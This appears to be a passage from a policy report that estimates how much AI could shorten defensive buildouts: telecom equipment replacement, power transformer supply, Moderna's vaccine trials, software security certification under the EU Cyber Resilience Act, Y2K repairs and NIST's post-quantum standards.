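The most detailed evidence on the causes of delay is the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), a 1 May order that extended the deadlines of 27 recipients. It lists supply as the main reason for 13 of them, permits for seven, weather for three, access to customers' premises for two and a hold on payments for two. Of the 13 with supply problems, two were waiting for a disposal company and one for software, rather than for hardware. Nearly all the recipients had other reasons too, but the FCC discussed only the strongest, so the counts do not measure how many months each cause added.

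The providers' own updates support this. In the round before the June report, 35% reported trouble getting equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% problems with permits. Six months earlier, only 17% had reported supply problems. Supply may have worsened, but providers also stop sending updates once they finish, so later rounds include a higher proportion of difficult projects.

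Viaero, one of the providers, says that a crew cannot start work at a site until every piece of equipment is there, so a few late deliveries can disrupt work at several towers. Its late items included power distribution units, which AI data centres also need. Two other providers lacked equipment because of a memory chip shortage. NfinityLink, a small network operator, expected to wait up to 12 months for core network equipment because of data-centre construction, according to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks* (2026). Providers have an interest in blaming their suppliers, though the FCC asks for documents to support such claims. If the providers are right, the AI boom is slowing this defensive work because data centres need the same parts.

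Carriers have also had trouble getting tower crews. New Wave, in central Illinois, asked for its last equipment to be delivered by the end of 2025 but did not receive it until April. It then could not find a crew, because federal broadband projects were hiring them. Country Wireless had five towers left to finish in northern Wisconsin, whose owner allows only crews it has certified. The crew Country Wireless had booked withdrew, and the replacement was not available until September.

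Providers also have to keep the service running. Gogo, which connects aircraft to the internet, cannot operate its old and new networks at the same time, so it has to finish the software, test it in flight, get certification from the aviation regulator and update its customers' equipment before it switches the whole country over. Point Broadband could not replace its Huawei routers until it had changed the devices at 1,500 customers' premises, which required each customer to let someone in.

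Some delays depend on where the equipment is. Union Telephone has 115 sites on government or tribal land, where a permit typically takes 15 months and has taken as long as 51. The permits often allow work for three months a year or less. TelAlaska sends its equipment on barges that generally run only from May to September.

The security gain has come sooner than the completion figures suggest, because the danger comes from the old equipment. A provider can't certify that it has finished until it has also installed the replacements. Advantage Cellular had removed all of its Chinese equipment by April 2026 and was waiting for three new pieces. Nemont and Velocity had also finished removal but still needed replacements.

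### What AI could have saved

AI would have helped most between December 2020 and July 2022. It can compile an inventory from purchase records and network data, compare cost estimates with the catalogue and draft an application. That period was 23% of the programme's 80 months. If AI had made all the work in it four times faster, the programme would have finished about 14 months (17%) sooner. The real saving would be smaller, because officials still had to settle the rules and answer for spending public money.

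Preventing mistakes could be just as valuable. Pine Telephone began installing a new core router in January 2026 and found that its supplier had specified a model incompatible with the company's network. The right one was due at the end of May, with ten more weeks of adjustments after that. An AI system with accurate records of the network might have noticed the mismatch before anyone placed the order. AI could also reschedule crews when a delivery is delayed, but neither use would supply a missing antenna or an extra qualified crew.

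### Unsupported devices at the edge of a network

In February 2026 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls that stand between an office network and the internet. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, attackers favour these devices because they can be reached from outside and their makers no longer fix new flaws.

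The order puts the cheapest step first. Agencies must immediately update any device that runs an old version of its software if the maker still supports the device. According to *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Life Edge Devices Within 18 Months*, agencies then have three months to list their unsupported devices, 12 months to remove those whose support had already ended when CISA issued the order, and 18 months to replace the rest.

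AI could shorten the inventory, which takes three of the 18 months. Agencies can order replacements for the devices they already know about while they look for others, so finishing the inventory in a day would save less than that. AI might also find a forgotten device, which matters more to security than the time saved. An office firewall is much easier to replace than the equipment on an Alaskan tower, because it is usually a standard product and an agency needs nobody's permission to enter its own building.

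Other security rules can make replacements harder to get. In March 2026 the FCC restricted foreign-made routers, including hardware changes to models it had already approved, so a manufacturer that ran out of one memory chip could not simply switch to another. Mondaq's *FCC Allows Limited Hardware Changes to Covered List Routers* describes the waivers the FCC later granted because of component shortages. The restrictions mainly affected home routers, so federal agencies may have felt little effect.

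### Why a large transformer takes years

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity where a power station feeds the grid and lower it again near towns. Large ones are too heavy to move easily and too expensive to stock at every depot, so losing a few can leave an area short of power for a long time. Manufacturers also design each one for a particular project, and Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* gives this as the reason large units have the longest lead times (the time from order to delivery).

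Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* puts the average lead time at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. The consultancy's survey for the second quarter of 2025, reported by Power Magazine, gives 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for those that connect power stations to the grid. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, says some specialised units now take three to four years.

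The rise suggests that orders spend most of the lead time in a queue. In 2021, a manufacturer could design, build, test and deliver a transformer in about 50 weeks. If that work takes no longer now, an order spends at least 78 of the 128 weeks waiting for a place in the factory or for materials. AI can speed up the design. If design takes ten weeks and AI cuts that to zero, the lead time falls by at most 8%, and it doesn't fall at all if engineers already do the design while the order waits. Preparing tender documents faster would still get the buyer into the queue sooner.

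Demand for transformers has grown much faster than factories' capacity to make them. Since 2019, demand has risen by 274% for transformers at power stations and by 116% for those at substations, partly because of data centres. Power Magazine reports an estimated 30% shortfall of power transformers in 2025. If that means factories could meet 70% of demand, output would have to rise by 43% just to meet ordinary orders.

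New transformer factories face shortages too. Awesome Capital's *Power transformer lead times hit record* (2026) reports that only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores, and that the United States imports about 80% of its large transformers. Energy Storage Wire's *Eighty Weeks for a Transformer* says that the machines for making transformers take two to four years to obtain. Both sources are weak, an investment blog and an unsigned article, but their claims, if true, would help explain why high prices have not ended the shortage. Manufacturers also have little reason to build a factory unless they expect demand to last long enough to pay for it.

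### One transformer and a whole fleet

A lead time of 128 weeks tells a utility when one transformer will arrive. The time needed to replace many depends on how many the factories can spare each year:

years to finish = years until the first delivery + (units needed − matching spares) / units received per year

In an invented example, a country receives 700 large transformers a year and wants 1,000. Its government decides to replace 350 old ones and secures a tenth of the supply, or 70 a year. The first arrives after about 2.5 years and the last about five years later.

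| Change to the plan | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| Ten weeks less for design | 7.3 |
| 70 matching spares already in stock | 6.5 |
| 140 units a year instead of 70 | 5.0 |

Doubling the government's share of transformers helps most, but unless manufacturers make more, it leaves fewer for other buyers, who may include hospitals and new power stations.

Spares are far more useful after an attack than in a planned replacement. If an attacker destroys five transformers and the utility has five spares that fit, it has to move and install them but doesn't have to wait for new ones to be built. If the attacker destroys a sixth, the utility could wait more than two years for a replacement. A spare for one substation may not fit another, so a utility would get more from its spares if it used the same few designs at many sites. Building up a stock of spares also takes factory capacity,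 and is easier before an emergency than during one.

### Robots in factories and on towers

If the limits are factory output and skilled crews, robots directed by AI might ease both. Factories already use robots, but engineers have to program most of them for each task, which makes them a poor fit for custom products. A robot that could follow general instructions might wind coils for different transformer designs, and could work through the night. Other robots might climb towers where crews are scarce. The evidence so far is better for laboratories, where Hebenstreit and colleagues (2025) described automated chemistry and projected gains in physical research.

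That evidence doesn't easily apply to tower work or transformer manufacturing. The chemistry equipment handled small samples in a controlled room, whereas tower crews work outdoors at sites that vary, and transformer factories handle very heavy parts. Robots also wouldn't help Union get its permits or enable TelAlaska's barges to run in winter.

The larger objection is that somebody has to build the robots first. They need chips and motors, and the factories that make them need machines and power. If robots could do 1% of the work in a programme today and their number doubled every year, it would take more than six and a half years before they could do all of it. Robots that help to build other robots could shorten the doubling time, but the first factories would still take as long to build as ordinary construction does.

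American import rules add to the delay. *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions* (Neenan 2026) reports that in 2026 the FCC put foreign-made humanoid robots on its list of restricted equipment, so companies need a waiver to import new models. A bill that would have limited the ban to robots from designated adversaries, such as China, has stalled in committee. The ban has a defensive purpose, since a robot that a hostile government could control would be a security risk at a power station, but it leaves American factories with fewer robots to choose from.

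How much robots help therefore depends on the length of the head start. With nine months, a planner could rely only on robots already at work or in stock. With ten years, robots could add a great deal of factory capacity, and a government that expected to need it would have good reason to pay for the first factories now.

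## Testing and approving a medical defence: the Covid-19 vaccines

The time it took to replace Huawei's equipment depended largely on money, parts and crews. A vaccine also requires money, materials and skilled staff, but its developers must then wait until enough people have been exposed to the disease to show whether the vaccine prevents it. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good case for measuring that wait, because its design took almost no time and nearly every later step has a recorded date.

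### From a viral sequence to an authorised vaccine

Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the virus on 10 January 2020. Three days later, Moderna, an American biotechnology company, and researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) finalised the sequence of their vaccine (*The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*). Moderna completed the first batch for human use on 7 February (Pipeline Review, *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*) and announced on 24 February that it had shipped the vials to the NIH (Moderna, 2020).

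The vaccine then went through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly checks for side effects in a small group, phase 2 tests the dose in more people, and phase 3 measures protection in thousands. Moderna's phase 3 trial began on 27 July, according to *SARS-CoV-2*, a review of the virus and its treatments. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December. The trials overlapped, so the table gives the time until the next step began, which is shorter than each full trial.

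| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 10 to 13 January | 3 |
| Make the first batch | 13 January to 7 February | 25 |
| Test the batch and ship it | 7 to 24 February | 17 |
| Prepare the first injection | 24 February to 16 March | 21 |
| Phase 1, until phase 2 began | 16 March to 29 May | 74 |
| Phase 2, until phase 3 began | 29 May to 27 July | 59 |
| Phase 3, until the first analysis | 27 July to 7 November | 103 |
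| Analyse the data and apply | 7 to 30 November | 23 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |
| Whole job | 10 January to 18 December | 343 |

Design took less than 1% of the time, and the three trial periods took 69%. If an AI system had designed the same vaccine in a second, Americans would have got it three days sooner.

Even those three days depended on years of earlier work. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), which cells use to build copies of the spike that the virus uses to enter them. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and a good vaccine trains the immune system to recognise the shape it has beforehand. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, describe how researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had found two small substitutions that hold the spike in that shape.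 An mRNA vaccine built this way had also protected mice from a lethal dose of MERS. Within 24 hours of seeing the new virus's sequence, the team made the same two substitutions on a computer, without first confirming them by experiment.

Choosing mRNA saved far more time than designing the vaccine quickly did. Preparing the cells and purified protein for a protein vaccine typically takes more than a year, according to Corbett and colleagues, while manufacturers can make an mRNA vaccine in weeks. AI could bring similar time savings if, as Amodei expects, it finds new methods that replace slow steps.

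### What Operation Warp Speed ran in parallel

A vaccine typically takes ten years or longer to develop, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. In May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, which supported six vaccine candidates and aimed to produce 300 million doses, the first by January 2021.

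GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that the companies mostly followed the usual steps but overlapped them. Every company that reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. At least half began human trials before completing certain animal studies, and either ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on results from other vaccines of the same type. Most began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were running.

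Some companies also shortened the gaps between steps. One told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time took three weeks. This desk work became roughly nine times faster before today's AI models existed. AI could perhaps cut the three weeks to three days, but that would save less time than the company had already saved by treating the work as urgent.

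Manufacturing before the results are known risks a great deal of money, because a failed trial makes the doses worthless. The government took on much of that risk. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Early manufacture is worthwhile if

p × m × V > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the vaccine works, m is the number of months saved, V is the value of having it a month sooner, and C is the cost of the doses made in advance. Suppose the doses cost $1 billion, the vaccine has a 40% chance of working, and an early start saves four months worth $2 billion each. The expected gain is $3.2 billion and the expected waste is $0.6 billion. A company that earned only a small part of V might still refuse, which is a good reason for governments to pay.

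Speed also had a less obvious drawback. One company skipped the search for the smallest effective dose and chose a dose that looked safe and very likely to work. It accepted that it might be putting more vaccine than necessary into each vial while vaccine was scarce.

Early manufacture did not produce enough doses in time. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. Too few plants could fill sterile vials, and staff at one factory waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Healio's *FDA committee recommends authorizing second COVID-19 vaccine in US* (2020) quotes Monica Gandhi, an infectious disease specialist, who expected quick distribution and thought that 70% of Americans could be immune by the summer of 2021. Even on that hopeful forecast, protecting the population would take about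 six months after authorisation.

### Why an efficacy trial takes months

In a typical efficacy trial, half the participants get the vaccine and half get a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. Everyone then goes back to ordinary life, and researchers compare how many people fall ill in each group. The trial therefore cannot finish until enough people have caught the disease. If n people receive the placebo and a share r of them fall ill each month, the time needed to collect K cases is roughly

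months = K / (n × r)

In a hypothetical trial with 15,000 people on placebo and an infection rate of 0.25% a month, about 37 of them fall ill each month, so it takes four months to reach 150 cases. This count leaves out the vaccinated group, which adds few cases if the vaccine works well.

| Change to the trial | Cases a month | Months to reach 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 4 |
| 30,000 people on placebo | 75 | 2 |
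| Infection rate of 1% a month | 150 | 1 |
| Infection rate of 0.05% a month | 7.5 | 20 |
| Instant analysis of the results | 37.5 | 4 |

Instant analysis might save a week or two after the last case, but researchers must still wait for enough participants to fall ill. Doubling the number of participants halves that wait, provided that clinics can recruit them quickly. The dosing schedule adds a fixed delay. Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart and counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second, so no illness in a participant's first six weeks counted.

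The real trial had about 15,200 people in each group and needed 151 cases for its final analysis, according to FDA (2020), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers. It had 95 cases by 7 November and 196 two weeks later, because the American epidemic was surging. Such trials go fastest when the epidemic is at its worst, so a successful lockdown slows them.

Researchers could stop after fewer cases, but they would be less sure of the answer. With groups of equal size,

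efficacy ≈ 1 − (cases in the vaccine group / cases in the placebo group)

so one case against nine suggests that the vaccine prevents 89% of illness. However, a poor vaccine that prevented only 30% would produce a result at least that good about one time in 25, by luck. Moderna's first analysis had five cases against 90, which gives 94% and leaves hardly any room for luck. The final analysis also had enough cases to say something about severe illness (30 cases on placebo and none among the vaccinated) and about people of 65 or over, for whom the estimate was lower and less certain, at 86%.

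Safety checks impose a separate wait. The FDA asked for median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, because side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks and because it wanted some evidence that protection would not fade at once. On 7 November, with 95 cases, Moderna already had strong evidence that its vaccine worked, but median follow-up was only seven weeks. It passed the two-month mark later in November. Safety follow-up was by then what was holding up authorisation, so extra infections would have brought it forward very little.

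AI might shorten the wait for infections by better forecasting where the disease will spread, which would help researchers choose clinics. If the hypothetical trial ran in places where 0.5% of people were infected each month instead of 0.25%, it would reach 150 cases in two months instead of four. The two doses and two months of follow-up would still take about three months.

### Ways to replace a slow step

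Developers can reuse evidence from earlier vaccines that work in the same way. One Warp Speed company had done more than ten animal safety studies on its type of vaccine, found no concerns, and decided that it did not need separate ones for its Covid-19 vaccine. But the new part of a vaccine may do harm that the older vaccines did not. Some early vaccines against measles and another respiratory virus had made children sicker when they later caught the disease. Corbett and colleagues checked for this in mice, using a test that a developer relying entirely on older products would have skipped. They gave some mice too little vaccine to protect them fully, infected them, and found no sign of worse disease.

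An immune marker is a measurement, such as the level of certain antibodies in the blood, that predicts whether a person is protected. It could replace much of an efficacy trial, because researchers can take the blood sample two weeks after the last dose and a few hundred volunteers may be enough. Regulators already accept antibody levels when manufacturers update flu vaccines each year. But in 2020 nobody knew what level protected people from Covid-19, and large efficacy trials are the main way to find out. A marker established for one virus or type of vaccine may also be unreliable for another.

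In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, so they don't have to wait for the disease to spread. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers fall ill, a trial with 50 people in each group produces about 25 cases in the placebo group within a couple of weeks. The first such study of Covid-19 began in Britain in early 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. It had no vaccine group, and researchers first had to find a dose of virus that would infect people reliably. Researchers choose young, healthy volunteers to limit the danger, so the results can't show how well a vaccine protects old people. The method is also hard to justify for a disease that often kills and has no treatment.

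Emergency authorisation lets people have a vaccine before its developer has all the evidence for a full licence. American law requires, among other things, that it be reasonable to believe the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. For Covid-19 vaccines, which would be given to healthy people, the FDA also required a successful phase 3 trial. But it accepted two months of follow-up, whereas a licence application typically has at least six months for everyone in the trial. Moderna's vaccine got its full licence in January 2022, more than 13 months after its emergency authorisation.

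Having the vaccines months sooner saved many lives, but people took them while some questions remained open, because trials of this size cannot detect very rare side effects. Early American reports found 2.5 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Moderna's vaccine. At that rate, the roughly 30,000 doses in its trial would have caused less than a tenth of a case on average. Doctors recognised a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had been vaccinated. A longer trial would probably have missed it too, and a larger one that might have caught it would have delayed the vaccine by more months.

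### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of having a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, leads much of the work. A conventional efficacy trial cannot fit within 100 days at Moderna's 2020 pace, because the first volunteer would get a first dose on day 66 and a second on day 94, and the trial could not count a case of the disease in that volunteer until day 108.

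The plan is to do most of the work before the virus appears. It needs

1. prototype vaccines for each family of viruses that might cause a pandemic, already tested in people,
2. laboratories that detect a new virus and share its sequence quickly,
3. clinics with trained staff and trial plans that regulators have already seen,
4. immune markers that regulators will accept, and
5. factories that can switch to the new vaccine at short notice.

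Once the sequence is public, developers would put the new virus's protein into the prototype for its family and make a first batch. They would vaccinate a modest number of volunteers, compare their immune response with the marker, and apply for emergency authorisation. Larger trials would continue afterwards. Developing the prototypes is also a big job. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other virus families known to infect people, and researchers had studied coronaviruses for years before 2020.

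AI is most useful here before the 100 days begin. CEPI has funded researchers who use AI to choose which part of a virus a vaccine should contain, and AI can also search for likely vaccine designs for virus families that have had little attention. Better forecasts and faster paperwork would help later. But each prototype must still be tested in people, and an AI system that predicts an immune marker from laboratory data needs evidence from real infections before a regulator can trust it.

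Uganda provides the best example so far of how preparation speeds up a vaccine trial. When it declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in September 2022, the first trial doses took 79 days to arrive, and by then the outbreak was nearly over. In the next outbreak, in early 2025, a trial began four days after the declaration because doses were already in the country. The trial still could not measure efficacy because the outbreak ended after about a dozen confirmed cases. Funding for preparation has been unsteady. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA had made the 2020 timetable possible.

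### Approving a software fix

Nobody can remove a vaccine from the body after injection, so it makes sense to test it thoroughly first. Operators can often reverse a software update, especially after a staged release, and regulators let manufacturers release updates much faster than vaccines.

Under FDA guidance from 2016, medical device manufacturers generally don't need the agency's review before releasing a change that only strengthens a device's security, though they must still test the change and keep records. Since 2023, the FDA has also required makers of new connected devices to have a plan for finding and patching security flaws before they can sell the device. Approval is therefore seldom the longest step. In 2017, the agency approved a security update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers. Installing it took around three minutes, but each patient had to visit a clinic because a failed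 update could stop the pacemaker from working.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of products with software, including cameras and robot lawn mowers. Manufacturers must assess the risks, handle flaws and provide security updates for a stated period. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting took effect on 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

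*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that the Act assumes assessment and attack both happen at a human pace. A product must have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, and the manufacturer has to reassess it only after changing it substantially. An AI agent might find a serious flaw a week later, for around $100 an attempt. The product would then be easy to attack, but its certificate would remain valid because the product had not changed. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can handle many reported flaws at once, since manufacturers may deal with the most dangerous first, but that it cannot handle the speed of attacks.

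His evidence includes a dataset in which the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The dataset covers only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small and shrinking share of the total. He also acknowledges that most of the fall came before capable AI agents existed. The data still support his claim that a check on the day of sale soon goes out of date.

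Mayoral-Vilches proposes that an AI agent should test and defend each product continuously, and that the certificate should confirm this protection is running. In his controlled evaluations, an attacking agent achieved 79% of its goals against an undefended humanoid robot and 14% against a defended one. For a lawn mower, the figures were 75% and 8%. He works for Alias Robotics, which makes the defensive product he tested. The product combines the AI agent with a firewall and other conventional protections, and the comparison does not separate their effects, so a firewall alone might have stopped many of the attacks.

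The Act is also less static than he suggests. Manufacturers have to keep fixing flaws after the sale, and a security update that lowers risk without changing the product's purpose does not normally require a new assessment. Most manufacturers are also allowed to assess their own products, so few urgent patches should have to wait for an official. His criticism is stronger when it concerns how much a buyer can infer from an old certificate.

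Continuous testing would help with that, but it makes independent assessment more important. If a manufacturer's agent both defends a product and checks it, the same mistake can affect both the defence and the check, as happened with CrowdStrike's program and its checker. The vaccine trial had protections against this kind of error. A committee judged which illnesses counted as cases, the FDA itself checked the data behind Moderna's first analysis, and outside advisers debated the result in public. These checks fitted into the 18 days of review, partly because the agency accepted a less thorough check of the final figures, which agreed with the earlier ones.

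An outside assessor of software could save time by examining the manufacturer's process for making patches instead of each patch. It could attack a sample of products with methods the manufacturer has not seen, confirm that monitoring is switched on, and publish the failures. Patches could still go out as soon as the manufacturer had tested them. Mayoral-Vilches himself expects people to supervise the agents, warns that a defensive agent gives attackers a new target, and notes that constant protection would cost small manufacturers money. A lawn-mower company might reasonably rely on one outside test a year. But a bad update to a device such as a pacemaker could kill someone before anyone reversed it, so a regulator has good reason to insist on seeing the evidence before the update goes out.

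## Coordinating a change across countries: the Year 2000 repair and post-quantum cryptography

Unlike a vaccine, which one regulator can approve for a whole country, some protections work only if organisations in many countries change their systems in compatible ways, and nobody has the authority to order all of them to do it. The Year 2000 repair was a change of this kind, and so is the move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The Year 2000 repair had a known deadline, but the deadline for the new encryption depends on when quantum computers will be able to break current encryption, which nobody knows.

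### The two-digit year

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of the year. When 1999 ended, many programs would read "00" as 1900. A pension system calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 0 and get minus 60. Programs could also miss the leap day in 2000. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, as 2000 is, and Smith, Müller and Tilley (1997) warned in *The Year 2000 Problem* that few existing systems included that rule.

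Programmers could expand every stored date to four digits, which was thorough and expensive. They could also pack a four-digit year into the old two-digit space. A cheaper method, windowing, left the stored data alone and guessed the century:

year = 2000 + yy if yy < 70, otherwise 1900 + yy

This works until 2069, and only if no date in the system is earlier than 1970, so a program that handles pensioners' birth dates needs a different rule.

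Each repair was simple, but there were many of them. One application could contain 40 or 50 date formats, and a tenth of its code might need changing. Some organisations had lost access to up to 20% of their source code. A consultant who had offered several organisations a free trial analysis of a million lines of code told Smith and colleagues that he found several orders of magnitude more faulty lines every time than the head of computing had estimated.

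### Where the effort went

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for American federal agencies, divides the work into five phases:

1. awareness, in which managers learn of the problem and appoint a team,
2. assessment, in which staff list their systems and decide which matter most,
3. renovation, in which they repair, replace or retire each system,
4. validation, in which they test the results, and
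5. implementation, in which they put the new versions into use.

GAO wanted agencies to finish renovation by mid-1998 because it expected validation to take more than a year and use over half of the budget. In August 1997, only 12 of the 24 main departments and agencies had finished their assessment. The other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected cost.

Smith and colleagues gave a similar breakdown. Listing the systems, finding the dates and repairing them took about 30% of a project and testing took at least 50%, leaving at most 20% for planning and installation. Testing took so long partly because nobody had real data from after 1999 to compare the results with, so people had to check them by hand. Staff also could not set the clock forward on a computer that was paying benefits that day. They needed a duplicate system or a weekend when the computer was not in use.

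Today's AI would shorten assessment and renovation most. The evidence for this is unusually good, because ordinary automated tools already shortened both in the 1990s. In 1996 experts put the cost of repairs at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. The cost fell to a few cents per line, according to International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), the final report of a body that coordinated the work between countries. The trade journalist Flood reports that a commercial tool cut the University of Minnesota's search for affected code from eight and a half months to six weeks. AI could also handle obscure programming languages for which no tool existed, and reconstruct some of the lost source code from the compiled programs.

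Amdahl's law shows that this would have sped up a whole project only a little without faster testing. In the table, analysis and repair make up 30% of the project, testing 50% and the rest 20%.

| Work that AI speeds up | Effort left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and repair, ten times | 73% | 1.4 |
| The same, and testing twice | 48% | 2.1 |
| The same, and testing ten times | 28% | 3.6 |

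These are shares of effort, so they only roughly indicate time. A tenfold gain in testing may be realistic for a program that runs on its own. Between 1901 and 2099 the calendar repeats every 28 years, so a tester can take records from 1972, add 28 to every year, and check that the repaired program gives the same answers with every date shifted by 28 years. An AI agent could write and run thousands of such tests.

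Speeding up the work with AI is much less realistic when two organisations have to test together. A bank can check alone that it writes dates correctly, but it needs the other bank to confirm that a payment arrives, so that test has to wait until both are ready. Testing every pair of n banks takes n(n − 1)/2 tests, or 190 for 20 banks. If all 20 instead test against one shared system, they need only 20 tests, though somebody has to build that system and persuade everyone to use it. The OECD's *The Year 2000* (1998), written 16 months before the deadline, called for more testing across borders. Even the governments that others regarded as leaders generally said they had done less than half of the work on their own systems.

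### The International Y2K Cooperation Center

In January 1998, fewer than ten developing countries had a national programme for the Year 2000 repair. That December, officials from over 120 countries met at the United Nations and asked for a coordinating body. This body, the International Y2K Cooperation Center, opened with World Bank money in February 1999, less than 11 months before the date change, and closed in March 2000.

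About every ten days it sent a bulletin to more than 400 people in over 170 countries, with advice on how to run a national programme, find faulty equipment and prepare for failures. It helped to organise 45 regional conferences, and 159 countries reported their condition to it before and after midnight, but it repaired no systems itself. Governments and the World Bank gave poorer countries over $100 million in direct help and lent them another $169 million, a tiny fraction of the estimated $200 billion that private organisations spent worldwide.

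The Center could approach governments with the backing of the UN and the World Bank, but it was never formally part of either. Its staff thought a more formal status might have caused damaging delays. They still needed formal channels when a government or institution had to approve spending, and some channels were far quicker than others. Towards the end of 1999, if one institution hesitated, the organisers went to another instead of asking again.

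*The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation on Information Infrastructure Security* (Bosch, 2017) calls the level of cooperation unprecedented. Bosch had been one of the four independent reviewers of the Center's report. The Center itself acknowledged that the circumstances were favourable. Every country faced the same threat on the same day, and none stood to gain from another's failure. A country that had repaired its own systems could still suffer if a neighbour's power or payments failed.

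### Did the countries that did less fare as well?

Very few serious failures followed, and critics soon asked whether governments and companies had wasted their money. The OECD had collected forecasts of the worldwide cost ranging from $300 billion to $1.6 trillion, though the highest included $300 billion for lawsuits and damages. The US government spent more than $8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bug Watchers Scan Globe, Report All Systems Go*. Yet countries that started late and spent little seemed to fare just as well that night.

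The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied with an index of spending adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, which still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center said that countries more dependent on computers had spent proportionately more, some costs were easier to see than others, and countries that started late had cheaper tools.

Sweden's figure was 159 times Bulgaria's, and cheaper repair tools cannot explain much of a gap that size. If analysis and repair were about 30% of a project, doing them for free would still leave 70% of the cost. Late starters must have saved on testing as well, and the Center had a better argument for that saving. Early starters did not know which power stations, lifts and chemical plants contained faulty chips, so they checked them all. They found serious risks in only a few kinds of equipment and published the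 results, which let others skip most of the checks. A failure in control equipment often meant only that an operator saw wrong information on a screen while the service continued.

This partly supports both sides. Those who started early paid for many tests that found little, but nobody could have known that without running them. The case for repairing financial and business software is stronger, since many of those programs would otherwise have stopped or produced wrong results.

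The evidence on outcomes is also poor. Japan made its institutions report every glitch that might be related to the date change, while most other countries may have asked only for serious ones, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *IYCC Conference Call (5)*. A comparison of reported failures would therefore make Japan look unusually bad. Some harm took months to notice. After the New Year, a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly told more than 150 of them that their babies had a low risk of Down's syndrome. Staff discovered the error in May. The Center also had an obvious interest in concluding that the work had been necessary.

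Copying the countries that started their Year 2000 repairs late would be dangerous in a defensive buildout. Waiting made sense for the Year 2000 problem because repairs were getting cheaper every month and the date would affect prepared and unprepared countries at the same time, whereas attackers can look for whoever is late.

### A deadline that nobody knows

When a browser connects to a bank, key agreement gives the two computers a secret key that nobody listening can work out, and a digital signature proves that the other computer belongs to the bank. Both methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly.

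Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break a common type of encryption key, but estimates of the required size have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and a colleague estimated that it would take about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million.

Attackers can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later, so the danger starts before the machine exists. Michele Mosca, a Canadian researcher, put this as an inequality. An organisation has a problem if

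x + y > z

where x is how long its data must stay secret, y is how long it needs to change its encryption, and z is the time until somebody has a suitable quantum computer. Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years, needs eight years to change over, and has 15 years before such a machine appears. The records it sends in the last week before the change will need protection until year 28, and will have it only until year 15. Cutting y to one year would not save the records it sends this year, since 20 is already more than 15, but would stop seven more years of records from joining them.

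### From NIST's call to a standard

NIST, the American standards institute, asked the world's cryptographers in December 2016 for methods that a quantum computer could not break. It published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is for key agreement, and the other two are for signatures.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers prepare their proposals | December 2016 to November 2017 | 11 |
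| Researchers attack them and NIST chooses | November 2017 to July 2022 | 56 |
| NIST writes the standards and consults | July 2022 to August 2024 | 25 |
| Whole job | December 2016 to August 2024 | 92 |

The 56 months of attacks were the most useful part. NIST accepted 69 proposals as complete, and cryptographers found flaws in many of them. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later two other researchers broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour on one processor core. By then, SIKE had been open to public examination for almost five years.

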